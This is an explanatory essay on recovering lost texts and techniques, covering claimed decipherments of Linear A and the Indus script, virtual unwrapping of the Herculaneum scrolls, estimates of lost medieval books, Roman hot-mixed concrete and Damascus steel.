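Scholars can pronounce a good deal of Linear A but can't understand it. The Greeks who took over Crete adapted its signs to make Linear B, and the two scripts share about 60 syllable signs. Reading Linear A aloud relies on the shared signs having kept roughly the same sounds, which is likely for many of them but hard to prove for each.

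Nobody has convincingly linked the language of Linear A to any other (Thomas 2022, *Reflections on Morphology in the Language of the Linear A Libation Formula*), and it isn't certain that the script records only one language. Earlier scholars proposed Luwian, a language of ancient Turkey, and West Semitic, the group that includes Hebrew. Others have read some of the same inscriptions as Greek. Thomas studies a set of stone vessels, many of them from mountain sanctuaries, that carry a more or less fixed series of words, probably dedications to a god or gods. The repetition helps in comparing word forms, but a second copy adds much less evidence than a new text of the same length would.

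Elizabeth Barber, who wrote *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974), has calculated how much text it takes to decipher different kinds of script. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that we still have too little Linear A text if its language is unrelated to any we know, and barely enough if it is related to one. She adds that with too little text, a reading can be neither proved nor disproved. Her favourite cautionary example is the Phaistos disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete that enthusiasts have claimed to decipher many times, once as a hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur.

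Barber also says that Linear A shows almost no changing word endings. If so, the method Kober used on Linear B, which relies on such endings, can be applied to very little of Linear A.

### Di Mino's Semitic reading

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, said he had deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), by a writer who knows him socially, describes his method. He was studying the opening word of the dedications, which appears in different forms at five sanctuaries. He could sound out all of it except one sign, which scholars call \*301 because it has no counterpart in Linear B. Di Mino read it as *na*, which made the end of the word na-wa-ya, and he connected this with the Semitic root n-w-y, "to dwell". He then proposed values for 40 signs, 13 of them with no accepted sound before, and a dictionary of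 408 words. He concluded that the language was an extinct relative of Hebrew and that the dedications resemble later Hebrew prayers, except that they address a goddess.

AI had a smaller part in this than some headlines suggested. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write scripts that searched and cross-referenced the inscriptions. According to an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff with a correction on this point, he had the idea himself and used his own knowledge to make the comparisons with Semitic inscriptions.

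In the first step, he knew the sounds *wa* and *ya* and was free to choose the consonant in front of them. Hebrew alone has several roots that would fit. With *l* the word would mean "to join", with *q* "to hope", and with *ts* "to command", and a worshipper might have carved any of them on an offering table. So a suitable word with *na* is weak evidence for that reading. The evidence is even weaker when the proposed language is Semitic, because the basic meaning of a Semitic word lies in its consonants while the vowels change with the grammar. Each Linear A sign joins one consonant to one vowel, so someone looking for a Semitic root can disregard half of what the sign records. For this reason, Barber names Semitic as a type of language that would need more text.

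None of this shows that Di Mino is wrong. If the value *na* also produced good Semitic words in inscriptions he had not yet looked at, it would begin to be credible. He says his readings clear up some problems in Linear B and supply values for five of its unread signs. Specialists can test this claim because they know the language of Linear B. AI Clambake reported in June that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work. Neither group seems to have published a verdict by early December 2026.

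The Conversation's article rightly argues that almost any hypothesis will have scattered matches in so little text. But it goes too far in saying that only a time machine could check a reading of a truly undeciphered language. A tablet with pictures of pots confirmed the 1952 decipherment of Linear B. Another such tablet may be buried in Crete, and it could test a decipherer's sign values for Linear A if she published them before it was dug up. A successor mind's reading could be tested the same way.

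### The Indus script: is it writing at all?

The Indus civilization flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE and left some 4,000 inscribed objects, most of them small seals, tablets and pots. The inscriptions are extremely short. The 2,511 analysed in Nair (2026), *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, average 4.4 signs each, and 595 are exact duplicates of others. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) counts only eight texts longer than 15 signs, and the longest has 17. No one has found a parallel text in a known language. Scholars don't know what language the people spoke, and they know of no later script that descends from theirs.

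Researchers also disagree on how many signs there are. The standard lists have 417 and about 398, while the one Nair uses has 584, because its compilers more often counted two similar shapes as different signs. For 584 signs, the unicity distance at 2 bits would rise from about 1,440 to about 2,270. Anyone who used the seals would have known which differences mattered, but a modern reader has lost that information too.

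In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the Indus signs don't record language. They pointed out that the texts are very short, that long phrases hardly ever repeat, and that many signs appear only once. On their view the signs worked more like coats of arms, which can tell an informed viewer a great deal without spelling out words. If they are right, the signs have no sound values, and every phonetic decipherment is mistaken.

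Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in 2009 by measuring how uncertain the next sign is when the current one is known. The Indus texts fell in the same range as real languages. Nair gets a similar result, with about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per sign compared with 4.6 when he shuffles the signs within each inscription. The order of the signs therefore follows rules, but Sproat objected, and Nair agrees, that the order of a well-organised set of emblems could too.

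Nair also compared the Indus texts with two computer-generated systems that encode no language, one imitating heraldry and the other office records. Neither matched. For example, about 33 percent of the Indus signs appear only once, compared with 10 percent in the artificial heraldry and 44 percent in the artificial records. This counts against those two models, but an emblem system could be built in many other ways, and Nair describes his generators as rough stand-ins.

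In *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, Raghavendra (2026) invented a state whose officials stamp their seals with signs for gods, guilds, ranks and goods, and used a program to generate 3,000 inscriptions. Every inscription has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. The invented seals gave the same result as the Indus texts on all six tests that he could reproduce exactly, and similar results on many others. One published method classified them as syllabic writing. Raghavendra designed the system with these tests in mind, so his result doesn't show how common such systems are. But it does show that an emblem system can pass the tests, so passing them can't prove that the Indus signs record speech.

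### Readings in several languages

He then tried to decipher his own invention. A program assigned a letter to each sign and searched for the assignment that turned the most inscriptions into strings of dictionary words.

| Language | Inscriptions "read" | Read among those kept out of the search | Read with random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 74% | 7% |
| Sanskrit | 88% | 61% | 6% |
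| Tamil | 68% | 44% | 9% |

All of these readings are false, because the signs have no sounds. The middle column is particularly troubling because the false keys still beat random ones by a wide margin on texts that were kept aside. Keeping texts aside is the usual way to catch a false pattern, but here it only lowered the scores. A string of four or five letters is easy to cut into dictionary words if the key favours common letters, and a key can be fitted to do that without capturing anything true about the signs.

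In another, more revealing test, Raghavendra allowed the Sanskrit search some of the liberties that real decipherers take, such as optional vowels and merged sounds, and ran it on six different samples of the inscriptions. Each sample produced a key that could read over 93 percent of the texts, but the six keys agreed on only about 9 percent of the sign values. If a key were right, searching a new sample should produce most of the same values.

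Raghavendra had in mind a 2024 paper, *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, in which yajnadevam said he had read the inscriptions as grammatical Sanskrit by treating the script as one of Shannon's ciphers. Raghavendra's program only approximates that method, because the paper leaves many steps unspecified. But the experiment shows why Shannon's formula can't confirm such a reading. The formula gives the length of text at which only one key still fits, provided the text is in the assumed language and the rules are fixed. It doesn't cover a text that is in another language or in none.

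### Raj's Tamil reading

The Tamil Nadu government has offered a million dollars for a decipherment of the Indus script since January 2025. The BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* reported that researchers were confident nobody would claim the prize soon. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions.

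National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes Raj's method. Claude first told him that the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone, so Raj asked how people had deciphered Linear B without one. He and his collaborators then assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles, arranged as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. The AI judged what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and looked up the word for it in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a family of languages spoken mainly in eastern India. It then assessed which language's names best fitted the seals, and ranked Tamil first. Raj says he has deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86 percent of the legible signs in the texts.

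The idea that the pictures record an early relative of Tamil is decades old and reasonable. In many languages of that family, the word for fish, *mīn*, sounds the same as the word for star, so a drawing of a fish could have stood for a star or for a name containing that word. Early scripts often used puns like this.

But the method resembles Ventris's less than Raj suggests. Because Linear B's signs shared consonants and vowels, a correct value for one sign constrained many others, and a wrong value soon produced nonsense elsewhere. If each Indus sign is a separate word, a mistake about the fish sign doesn't expose a mistake about the jar sign. The pictures don't settle what the signs mean either, because a sign that looks like a man with a stick could mean a guard, a herdsman, a traveller or the stick itself.

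As a control, Raj's team scrambled the signs on the seals and tried to read them again. If the scrambled seals were unreadable, that would suggest that the pattern in the real ones was genuine. This is a sensible test of whether the signs are ordered, but it can't show that they record a language, because scrambling destroys every kind of order. A system of emblems with the god first and the rank last would also do better than its scrambled version, as Raghavendra points out about shuffling tests in general. Tamil's lead over the other two languages doesn't mean much either, since one of the three had to come first even if the people of the Indus spoke none of them.

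Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tried a better control by running Japanese through Raj's code, which produced a reading of the same seal. He suspects that the method rewards languages with names that are easy to picture, and he concluded that the script has not been cracked. His test shows that the code can produce a reading in a language that nobody thinks the carvers knew, so a Tamil reading from the same code is weak evidence for Tamil. The test doesn't refute Raj's ranking, because a Japanese reading of one seal doesn't prove that Japanese would do as well as Tamil over the whole collection.

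By 4 December the work was still a preprint, and other people had also reported that the code failed their tests. Rao, who has used computers to study the script since 2009, told National Geographic that researchers shouldn't dismiss new methods out of hand but need rigour and peer review. No specialist seems to have endorsed the reading so far.

Raghavendra would find a decipherment more convincing if the decipherer published sign values before testing them, succeeded on inscriptions she had not used, and showed that one language does better than comparable alternatives. She should also get nearly the same values from different samples and predict something that archaeologists can check. Ventris's reading of Linear B passed the hardest of these tests when the tripod tablet was excavated, and a correct reading of the Indus signs could pass all of them if enough text survives.

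A successor mind could apply such tests more thoroughly than anyone has, to every recorded language and to thousands of invented emblem systems. It might then conclude with confidence that the existing inscriptions don't settle the question. To go further, it would probably have to dig. Indus merchants traded with Mesopotamia, whose script scholars can read, and archaeologists have found Indus seals there. A tablet with the same names in both scripts may exist, and finding one would help more than any improvement in the software.

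## The Herculaneum scrolls: reading text that was thought destroyed

Scholars can see the Indus signs clearly but don't know what language, if any, they record. Most of the Herculaneum scrolls, by contrast, are in Greek, which many people can read, but the writing was inside charred rolls that fell apart when anyone tried to open them.

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a grand seaside house now called the Villa of the Papyri. In the 1750s excavators found more than a thousand scrolls there and at first took them for logs, as Howarth (2026) recounts in *'Thought to be lost forever'*. The heat had turned the papyrus to charcoal, but there was too little air for it to burn away, so the sheets and the ink on them stayed more or less where they were.

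The Herculaneum library is the only large library to survive from the classical world, and much of it remains unread. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, count 179 unopened scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. If each is 9 to 12 metres long, together they would contain roughly two kilometres of papyrus and between 21,000 and 36,000 columns of text. Medieval copyists did not pass down any of the works that scholars have identified in the collection so far.

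### From charcoal to Greek

The computer scientist Brent Seales and his colleagues at the University of Kentucky developed the method, called virtual unwrapping. In 2016 they used it to read two columns of Hebrew in a burnt scroll from En-Gedi in Israel. The Herculaneum scrolls were harder to read because their scribes mostly used carbon ink. *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025) explains that this ink absorbs X-rays almost exactly as the charred papyrus does. In 2023 Seales and two technology investors started the Vesuvius Challenge, a public contest that has since awarded about $2.2 million in prizes for progress on the problem.

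The first step is to scan the scroll. The team photographs it from every side and makes a nylon case to fit it. At the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, the scroll turns in a powerful X-ray beam, and a computer combines the X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture made of cubes 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre across. The data for one scroll takes up about 20 terabytes.

A slice through this scan looks like the end of a crushed roll of carpet. To find the sheet, a neural network marks the points that probably lie on its written side, and software grows a mesh through them. Where two layers press together, the mesh can slip from one to the other, which would join the beginning of one line to the end of another, so people check the mesh against the scan and correct it. For the scroll PHerc. 1667, this took about 25 hours for each of 31 turns, or nearly 800 hours in total.

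Software then flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible. It keeps a slab of the scan about 0.15 millimetres thick around the surface, since the trace of the ink may lie slightly above or below the mesh. Every point on the flat image corresponds to a location in the original scan, so a reader who doubts a letter can check the scan there.

The next step was to find the ink. Earlier attempts to open scrolls by hand had broken off fragments with exposed writing, which shows clearly in infrared photographs. The team matched these photographs to X-ray scans of the same fragments to train a second network to recognise inked papyrus. They ran it on the sealed scroll, had experts pick the most convincing results, and retrained it on those. They did five rounds of this for PHerc. 1667.

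The network produces an image, which people then read. Nine papyrologists (specialists in texts on papyrus) transcribed PHerc. 1667. They accepted a letter only if the mesh followed the papyrus closely there, its shape stayed the same when the software ran again, and they agreed on what it was. By convention, they put a dot under an uncertain letter and square brackets around letters they supplied where the papyrus is gone.

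### Is the writing really there?

A neural network trained on enough Greek might produce Greek letters from meaningless specks. Angelotti and colleagues guarded against this by giving the ink-detection network only one patch at a time, about 0.6 millimetres wide and much smaller than a letter. They also never trained it on letters or words, so it cannot fill in the missing parts of one.

Some risk remains, because people who know Greek chose the examples for the later rounds and may have favoured specks that looked like writing. They also had no answer key for the column they kept out of training, so they could only check whether more text became visible there. But the argument that confirmed the reading of Marmont's cipher applies here too. A network given no Greek vocabulary or grammar produced lines of grammatical Greek whose reasoning continues over several columns, and random specks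 would essentially never form such a text.

A second scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, provided a more direct check. Contestants won the 2023 grand prize by reading part of it from a scan with cubes about 7.9 thousandths of a millimetre across, in which the ink was not plainly visible. Nicolardi's *The final columns of PHerc.Paris. 4 revealed through virtual unwrapping* reports that they recovered portions of sixteen columns of an Epicurean treatise on perception and pleasure, with frequent mentions of food and music. When the team rescanned the scroll at the finer resolution in 2026, the ink appeared as bright flakes on the papyrus. Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) reports that the flakes match the 2023 text one-to-one.

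The contestants could not have used the new scan, so this was an independent check. Anyone can see the flakes in the raw slices. This matters because the software that outlined them was trained partly on people's annotations of flattened images, so its outlines alone would be weaker evidence. In PHerc. 1667 the ink isn't visible in the raw slices, so confidence in that text depends on the coherence of the Greek, the agreement of the readers, and the method's success on the other scroll.

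### How much of PHerc. 1667 was left

On 25 June 2026 the team announced that they had read the surviving text of PHerc. 1667 from end to end, the first time anyone has done this with a Herculaneum scroll without opening it. They had virtually unwrapped about 1.4 metres of papyrus with some 22 columns of Greek. Only the lower part of each column survives, up to twelve lines, and about 4 percent of the preserved surface has traces of ink that nobody could make out.

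The roll is about 8 centimetres high, and a full one would have measured 19 to 24. According to the University of Kentucky, a record from 1782 lists the same height, so the upper part was already missing by then. The outer layers were lost later, in attempts to open the roll. Someone tried in the nineteenth century, a conservator tried in 1969, and a third attempt in the 1980s pulled off ten fragments with a few isolated letters, after which scholars classified the roll as unreadable. These attempts reduced its diameter from 4.9 centimetres to 2 and its weight from 14 grams to about 6. According to Smithsonian magazine, more than half of its contents were lost in failed attempts to read it.

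The surviving text is a work of ethics about impulse, practical wisdom and how far people can improve. According to one passage, "we will inquire into something, but we will not grasp it" if we depart from our own nature. This sounds Stoic, and the last column names Aristocreon, the nephew and pupil of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. Federica Nicolardi, who leads the papyrologists, considers Chrysippus a good candidate for the author if the work is Stoic. She is cautious because nearly everything else in the library comes from the rival Epicurean school. A scribe would normally have written the title and author at the end of the roll, but these may have been in the missing upper part.

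The people who most wanted to read this scroll destroyed more of it after 1782, when it was lying in a collection, than the volcano's heat had. They couldn't have known that X-ray scanners would be invented, and the fragments that such efforts broke off other scrolls later helped to train the ink detector. But a successor mind that found an object it couldn't yet read would do well to leave it alone, and it could probably wait longer than an eighteenth-century king's librarian could.

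### Later results, and a doubtful letter

The same announcement covered three other scrolls. PHerc. 139 is Book 8 of *On Gods* by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Scholars had securely identified only Book 1 before, and they learned from a few letters of a title that the work had at least eight books. The team had also recovered more than 70 columns from PHerc. 172, a scroll in Oxford. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*, they unwrapped about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris. 4 the night before the announcement. The prize will go to whoever makes another complete scroll readable with no more than eight hours of human work.

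Researchers are reading other scrolls a few letters at a time. The contest pays 50,000 dollars for the first ten letters found in an area of four square centimetres on a scroll that nobody has read. It awarded this prize for PHerc. 343 and PHerc. 306B in October 2026, and for PHerc. 211, 846A and 846B in November. The new readings include "of this man" and, probably, "all things together".

One stroke changed how papyrologists read a phrase in PHerc. 306B. Henderson and Nicolardi report in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (2026) that the judges received 25 submissions. For almost a month several of them had agreed on the letters *todiauto*, but the traces that followed could have been an *m* or an *n*. Then Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill submitted an image that showed one more diagonal stroke, and the papyrologists agreed that the traces were *ai*. The whole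 phrase is therefore plausibly *to di' hauto haireton*, "that which is in itself desirable".

The papyrologists read *ai* from a stroke that is physically in the scroll. They put dots under four of the letters after it, and they justify those letters partly by citing similar expressions in Aristotle, Sextus Empiricus and Philodemus. Using these parallels to fill gaps is reasonable here, and other scholars can see from the dots how much to rely on those letters.

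The method may not work on every scroll. Angelotti and colleagues say that the software still fails where the layers are badly crushed, and that the ink signal varies with the recipe and the damage. Better scans will probably fix some of those failures, but they can't recover text where the ink has flaked off and left no mark.

### What a gap-filling model adds

Google DeepMind and a group of historians built Aeneas, an AI model that helps scholars work on damaged Latin inscriptions, including by suggesting missing words. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues presented it in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained it on about 176,000 inscriptions and tested it by hiding letters in texts whose wording they knew. For gaps of up to ten letters, its top twenty suggestions included the right answer 73 percent of the time. When the model also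 had to work out how many letters were missing, the figure fell to 58 percent. Scholars of inscriptions often face this harder task, because a broken edge doesn't show how far the line continued.

A list of twenty suggestions that includes the right one is useful to a historian looking for ideas, but it doesn't establish the original text. Aeneas also finds similar inscriptions, which the historians who tested it considered a helpful starting point in 90 percent of cases. This may be more valuable, since the inscriptions are real texts that a historian can examine.

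Suppose a gravestone has broken off after the words "to his wife". Of a thousand comparable stones that survive whole, 600 continue with *carissimae* ("dearest"), 300 with *bene merenti* ("well-deserving") and 100 with something unusual. A good model's top prediction is *carissimae*, with a probability of 60 percent. The counts alone already justify that figure, and by the data processing inequality, writing the word into the gap can't raise it.

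But if half of a curved letter survived at the broken edge and could only be a C, *carissimae* would become much more probable, because the mason made that mark while carving the missing word. The ink in the scrolls is the same kind of evidence, even if it is faint and takes a lot of computing to detect.

The problem gets worse over many stones. If a thousand broken stones follow the same pattern and an editor fills every gap with the most likely word, she will be right about 600 times. But all thousand stones will now read "dearest", and the words of the hundred husbands who chose their own will be lost. If someone trains the next model on the restored texts without marking the restorations, it will assign "dearest" an even higher probability. Editors put restorations in square brackets to prevent this. A successor that rebuilt human culture by prediction would need a similar way to mark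 its guesses, or it would gradually replace unusual people with typical ones in its record.

### Counting books that no longer exist

A surviving scroll can be scanned, but to judge how much a successor could recover, we also need to know how many texts have left no copy at all. In *Forgotten books* (*Science*, 2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues estimated this for medieval stories of knights and heroes. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they have failed to see.

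The method relies on the rarest finds. If an ecologist has seen nearly every species many times, she has probably missed few. If she has seen many of them only once, there are probably others that she has seen zero times. For stories, let f₁ be the number that survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. The estimated number of lost stories is then

$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

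Suppose twelve tales survive, six of them in only one manuscript each, three in two, and three in more than two. The estimate is 6²/(2 × 3), or 6 lost tales. That makes about 18 tales originally, of which two-thirds survive.

The formula assumes that chance alone determines which manuscripts survive and that each tale leaves λ surviving copies on average. The expected shares of tales with zero, one and two copies are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives e^(−λ), the share of tales with no surviving copies. When some tales were more popular than others, the formula underestimates the number of lost tales, so researchers treat the result as a minimum.

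Kestemont and colleagues counted 799 works in 3,648 surviving manuscripts, in Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish. They estimated that about 1,170 works once existed, of which 68 percent survive. To estimate the original number of manuscripts, they calculated how many would have had to be found before every one of those works appeared at least once. The result was around 40,000, so about 9 percent survive.

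More than two-thirds of the stories could survive the loss of nine-tenths of the books because many stories existed in several copies. Survival also varied by language, from about 81 percent of works in Irish to about 38 percent in English. One explanation the researchers suggest is that scribes in Ireland and Iceland spread their copying more evenly across stories. The effect can be large. If there are ten copies of each of ten tales, and each copy has a 10 percent chance of surviving, between six and seven tales should survive on average. If there are instead 91 copies of one tale and one copy of each of the other nine, the average is about two.

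These estimates assume that manuscripts were lost more or less independently, an assumption that fails when a library burns. They also undercount works that had little chance of surviving. Suppose the example of the twelve tales included a hundred others, each written down once, in a cheap booklet with a 1 percent chance of survival. About one of them should turn up. That would raise f₁ from six to seven and the estimate of lost tales from 6 to about 8, although the number actually lost would have risen by 99.

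### What was never kept

The method also doesn't count stories that nobody wrote down. The historian William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that fewer than one in ten people in the Roman Empire could read and write. Most farmers, enslaved people and women therefore left no texts of their own, and their songs and stories survive only where a literate person recorded them.

Fame did not ensure that an author's books survived. Ancient readers credited Chrysippus with more than 700 books, but none survives complete through copying. Sappho's poems filled about nine rolls in the ancient edition, but only one complete poem and many fragments remain. Papyrus rots in most climates, so a book usually lasted only if people in each period wanted it enough to pay for a new copy. For much of the Middle Ages in western Europe, those people were largely monks and clergy, who had limited use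 for love poetry or for a philosophy that denied divine providence, so such works fared much worse than schoolbooks.

The Herculaneum scrolls escaped that selection because they were buried, but one household had already chosen which books to collect. The owner, or whoever collected them, liked Epicurean philosophy, and Philodemus in particular. The scrolls may still contain surprises, and PHerc. 1667 seems to be one. Even so, reading all of them would reveal a great deal about what one wealthy circle of readers enjoyed, and much less about what their servants thought of it.

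Conquerors chose which parts of a defeated people's literature to keep. Pliny the Elder, who died in the eruption that buried the scrolls, wrote that when Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE, the Senate gave the city's libraries to African kings. The exception was a farming manual by a Carthaginian named Mago, which the Senate ordered to be translated into Latin. The libraries are lost, and the translation survives only in passages that later writers on agriculture quoted.

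## Roman concrete and Damascus steel: working out a process from its products

A wall or a sword comes without instructions, so anyone who wants to know how its makers worked has to reason backwards from the finished object. Researchers have tried this with Roman concrete and with the patterned blades called Damascus steel. Plenty of both survive in good condition, but no line of apprentices connects the original builders and smiths to the present.

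### Lime, ash and white lumps

Roman concrete starts with limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate. In a kiln at about 900 °C it gives off carbon dioxide and becomes quicklime. Quicklime reacts fiercely with water and turns into slaked lime:

$$\mathrm{CaCO_3 \rightarrow CaO + CO_2} \qquad \mathrm{CaO + H_2O \rightarrow Ca(OH)_2 + heat}$$

Slaked lime mixed with ordinary sand makes a mortar that hardens slowly as it takes carbon dioxide back from the air. Roman builders found that volcanic ash worked much better than sand. The ash contains silica and alumina in a form that reacts with lime and water, and the resulting binder hardens even under water.

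The concrete is also full of bright white lumps of lime, which researchers attributed to badly burnt limestone or careless mixing, among other causes. The best-known ancient recipe, from Vitruvius's *On Architecture* (about 25 BCE), made carelessness seem likely. In the standard English translation, it says "After slaking it, mix your mortar". Well-slaked lime is a smooth paste, so lumps looked like a mistake to anyone who took this as the normal Roman method.

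Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in a group led by Admir Masic of MIT, offered another explanation in *Hot mixing* after studying mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. They proposed that the builders mixed quicklime directly into the ash, with or without slaked lime, and let it react there. Parts of such a mix can get hotter than 200 °C. The heat dries the area around each piece of quicklime, so the outside of the piece reacts with the mortar while the inside survives as a lump.

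The lumps from Privernum are porous and cracked, as expected of quicklime, which swells when it takes up water. They also seem to contain vaterite, an uncommon form of calcium carbonate. In earlier laboratory work, quicklime formed vaterite at 20 to 40 percent humidity, but only the common form, calcite, above 60 percent. The lumps therefore probably formed with little water present, which would be unlikely if the lime had been added as a wet paste.

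Masic's group also thought the lumps might help the concrete last. When a crack runs through one, rainwater can dissolve some of its calcium and deposit it further along as calcite, which seals the crack. To test this, they made cylinders of modern mortar from Portland cement, fly ash, sand and water, some with added quicklime. They split the cylinders lengthwise and rejoined the halves with a half-millimetre gap. Ordinary concrete can seal cracks up to about 0.2 millimetres wide, so they first put the cylinders through two months of wetting and drying to separate that effect from any other. Then they ran water through the gap for 30 days. At first, 10 to 30 litres an hour got through. With quicklime in the mortar, calcite filled the crack and the flow fell almost to zero within one to three weeks. Water kept flowing through the cylinder without quicklime.

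So lime lumps can seal a fairly wide crack in new mortar. They are less certain to do so in an old wall, because after centuries they are largely calcium carbonate, which dissolves much less easily than fresh slaked lime. Seymour and colleagues expect the lumps' large surface area to partly compensate. The experiment tested only what the lumps do, and its result would have been the same if a bad kiln had produced the Roman ones.

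### How much a lump proves

Suppose an investigator is choosing between two processes, A and B, and finds some feature x in the product. By the rules of probability, her odds should change by the ratio of how often each process leaves that feature:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

If hot mixing left lumps 90 percent of the time and hurried work with slaked lime left them 60 percent of the time, finding lumps would multiply the odds of hot mixing by only 1.5. If both processes left them equally often, finding lumps would not change the odds, no matter how many walls contained them. An investigator needs a feature that one process nearly always leaves and the other hardly ever does, and unfinished work is a good place to look for one.

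### A building site at Pompeii

The eruption that buried the Herculaneum scrolls also interrupted builders repairing a house in Pompeii. Archaeologists excavated the house in January 2023, the month the hot-mixing paper came out. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), by a team that Masic also led, describes a large heap of dry material in one room, with the print of a shovel-like tool still in it. The heap consisted of volcanic ash and lime granules several millimetres across, and stood near an unfinished wall.

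A dry heap could have been quicklime or slaked lime, because a builder can slake lime with so little water that it ends up as a dry powder. Any quicklime in the heap has long since reacted with the air and become calcium carbonate, so the team had to work out what the carbonate had been before. One test measured isotopes of carbon and oxygen, the lighter and heavier versions of each element. Lime that hardens fast with little water ends up with more of the light isotopes than lime that hardens slowly in plenty of water. In the other test, the team ground the samples for increasing lengths of time, used infrared light to track how the crystals broke down, and compared the results with those from quicklime and slaked lime they had made themselves.

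Both tests matched the heap and the new wall to quicklime. They also detected some slaked lime on the site, which the builders seem to have used for repairs and for the plaster under wall paintings.

The heap is an independent check, since the hypothesis came from a wall in a different town and the heap could have contained slaked lime instead. The check is imperfect, though. Marie Jackson, a geoscientist at the University of Utah who studies Roman concrete, told Chemistry World that the evidence for quicklime at the site is not entirely clear, because quicklime turns into calcite so readily in air. The team also made its slaked comparison sample with seven parts water to one part lime, which is more like a paste than a dry powder. But the size of the granules favours quicklime, because slaking normally breaks lime into much finer particles.

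### What Vitruvius meant, and whether it mattered

Seymour and colleagues note that Vitruvius calls lime for plaster *macerata*, "soaked", but lime for structures *extincta*, "quenched". They suggest that the second word could refer to lime slaked together with the other ingredients, which would mean that Vitruvius has been misunderstood. Lancaster (2021), in *Mortars and plasters*, a survey of the ancient texts, takes both words to mean slaked. The rest of Vitruvius's chapter supports her, because he describes the burnt stone going into water, heating up and cooling off, and only then says how readily it mixes with sand.

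Lancaster describes how scribes damaged the text by misspelling words and inserting others, until the architect Leon Battista Alberti complained in 1450 that Vitruvius might as well never have written it. Modern translations rest largely on an edition that a friar, Giovanni Giocondo, pieced together from several manuscripts in 1511.

Perhaps the builders didn't follow Vitruvius. John Senseney, a historian of the ancient world, told CNN that little in later imperial buildings reflects what Vitruvius prescribed (Nicioli, *A Pompeii site reveals the recipe for Roman concrete*). If so, the most authoritative surviving book on Roman building is a poor guide to how Romans built. Our engineering textbooks could mislead a successor mind in the same way.

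Nobody knows how common hot mixing was. Laurence (2025), in *A 2,000-year-old building site reveals the raw ingredients*, warns against generalising from one house, and notes that Pliny the Elder blamed poor mortar for the collapse of buildings in Rome. Those buildings are gone and can't be sampled, so the surviving concrete suggests that the average Roman builder was better than he was. Jackson adds that the Romans certainly slaked lime for some concrete, and that at Trajan's Markets in Rome they deliberately used different mixes for pavements, walls and vaults.

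The lumps may also explain only part of the concrete's durability. Scientific American's *Meet the 1,900-year-old latrine helping explain how Roman concrete grew stronger* describes a July 2026 study in which Xiaohong Zhu and colleagues examined a never-restored latrine at Hadrian's Villa. Carbon dioxide from the air had slowly turned calcium compounds in the concrete into a fine web of calcite, which fills the pores and holds the material together.

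### The pattern in Damascus steel

A Damascus blade has pale swirling lines on nearly black metal. According to Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, two different processes give this appearance. In pattern welding, a smith joins sheets of high-carbon and low-carbon steel, then folds and rejoins the stack until it has many layers. The other kind of blade starts as a single ingot of Indian steel called wootz, and the pattern develops inside the metal. The finest wootz blades date from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries, after which the art was lost.

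The pale lines in a wootz blade are bands of cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon. John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, and Alfred Pendray, a bladesmith in Florida, spent years working out why the cementite forms bands. In their explanation, solid metal grows through the ingot in branches as it freezes, like frost on a window, and pushes impurities such as vanadium into the liquid between the branches. Hammering then flattens the impurity-rich regions into thin sheets. Each time the smith heats the blade, some of the cementite dissolves, and as the blade cools it tends to grow back where the vanadium is. After many rounds of heating, most of the cementite lies in the sheets, even if the steel contains well under a tenth of one percent vanadium. Grinding the surface cuts across the sheets and exposes them as wavy lines.

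Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues tested the explanation by making blades. *Damascus Steel Revisited* reports that the method reproduced both the surface pattern and the internal structure of genuine blades. They also compared slow-cooled ingots with fast-cooled ones. Slow cooling spaces the frozen branches further apart, so it should affect the bands if the explanation is right. The results supported the explanation.

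Old blades contain phosphorus, and when Pendray added some to his ingots, they cracked during forging. Baking an ingot for 10 to 12 hours in flakes of iron oxide prevented this by forming a rim of nearly pure iron that held the rest together. There is good evidence that the old smiths did the same. *The Continuing Study of Damascus Steel* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 2004) reports experiments on three-century-old bars from the armoury at Alwar in India. Pendray forged one partly worked bar further and got a typical Damascus pattern, and a cross-section showed that someone had given it the rim treatment. The smith would have ground off the rim to finish the blade, so the unfinished bar, like the heap at Pompeii, preserved evidence of a step that the finished product would have lacked.

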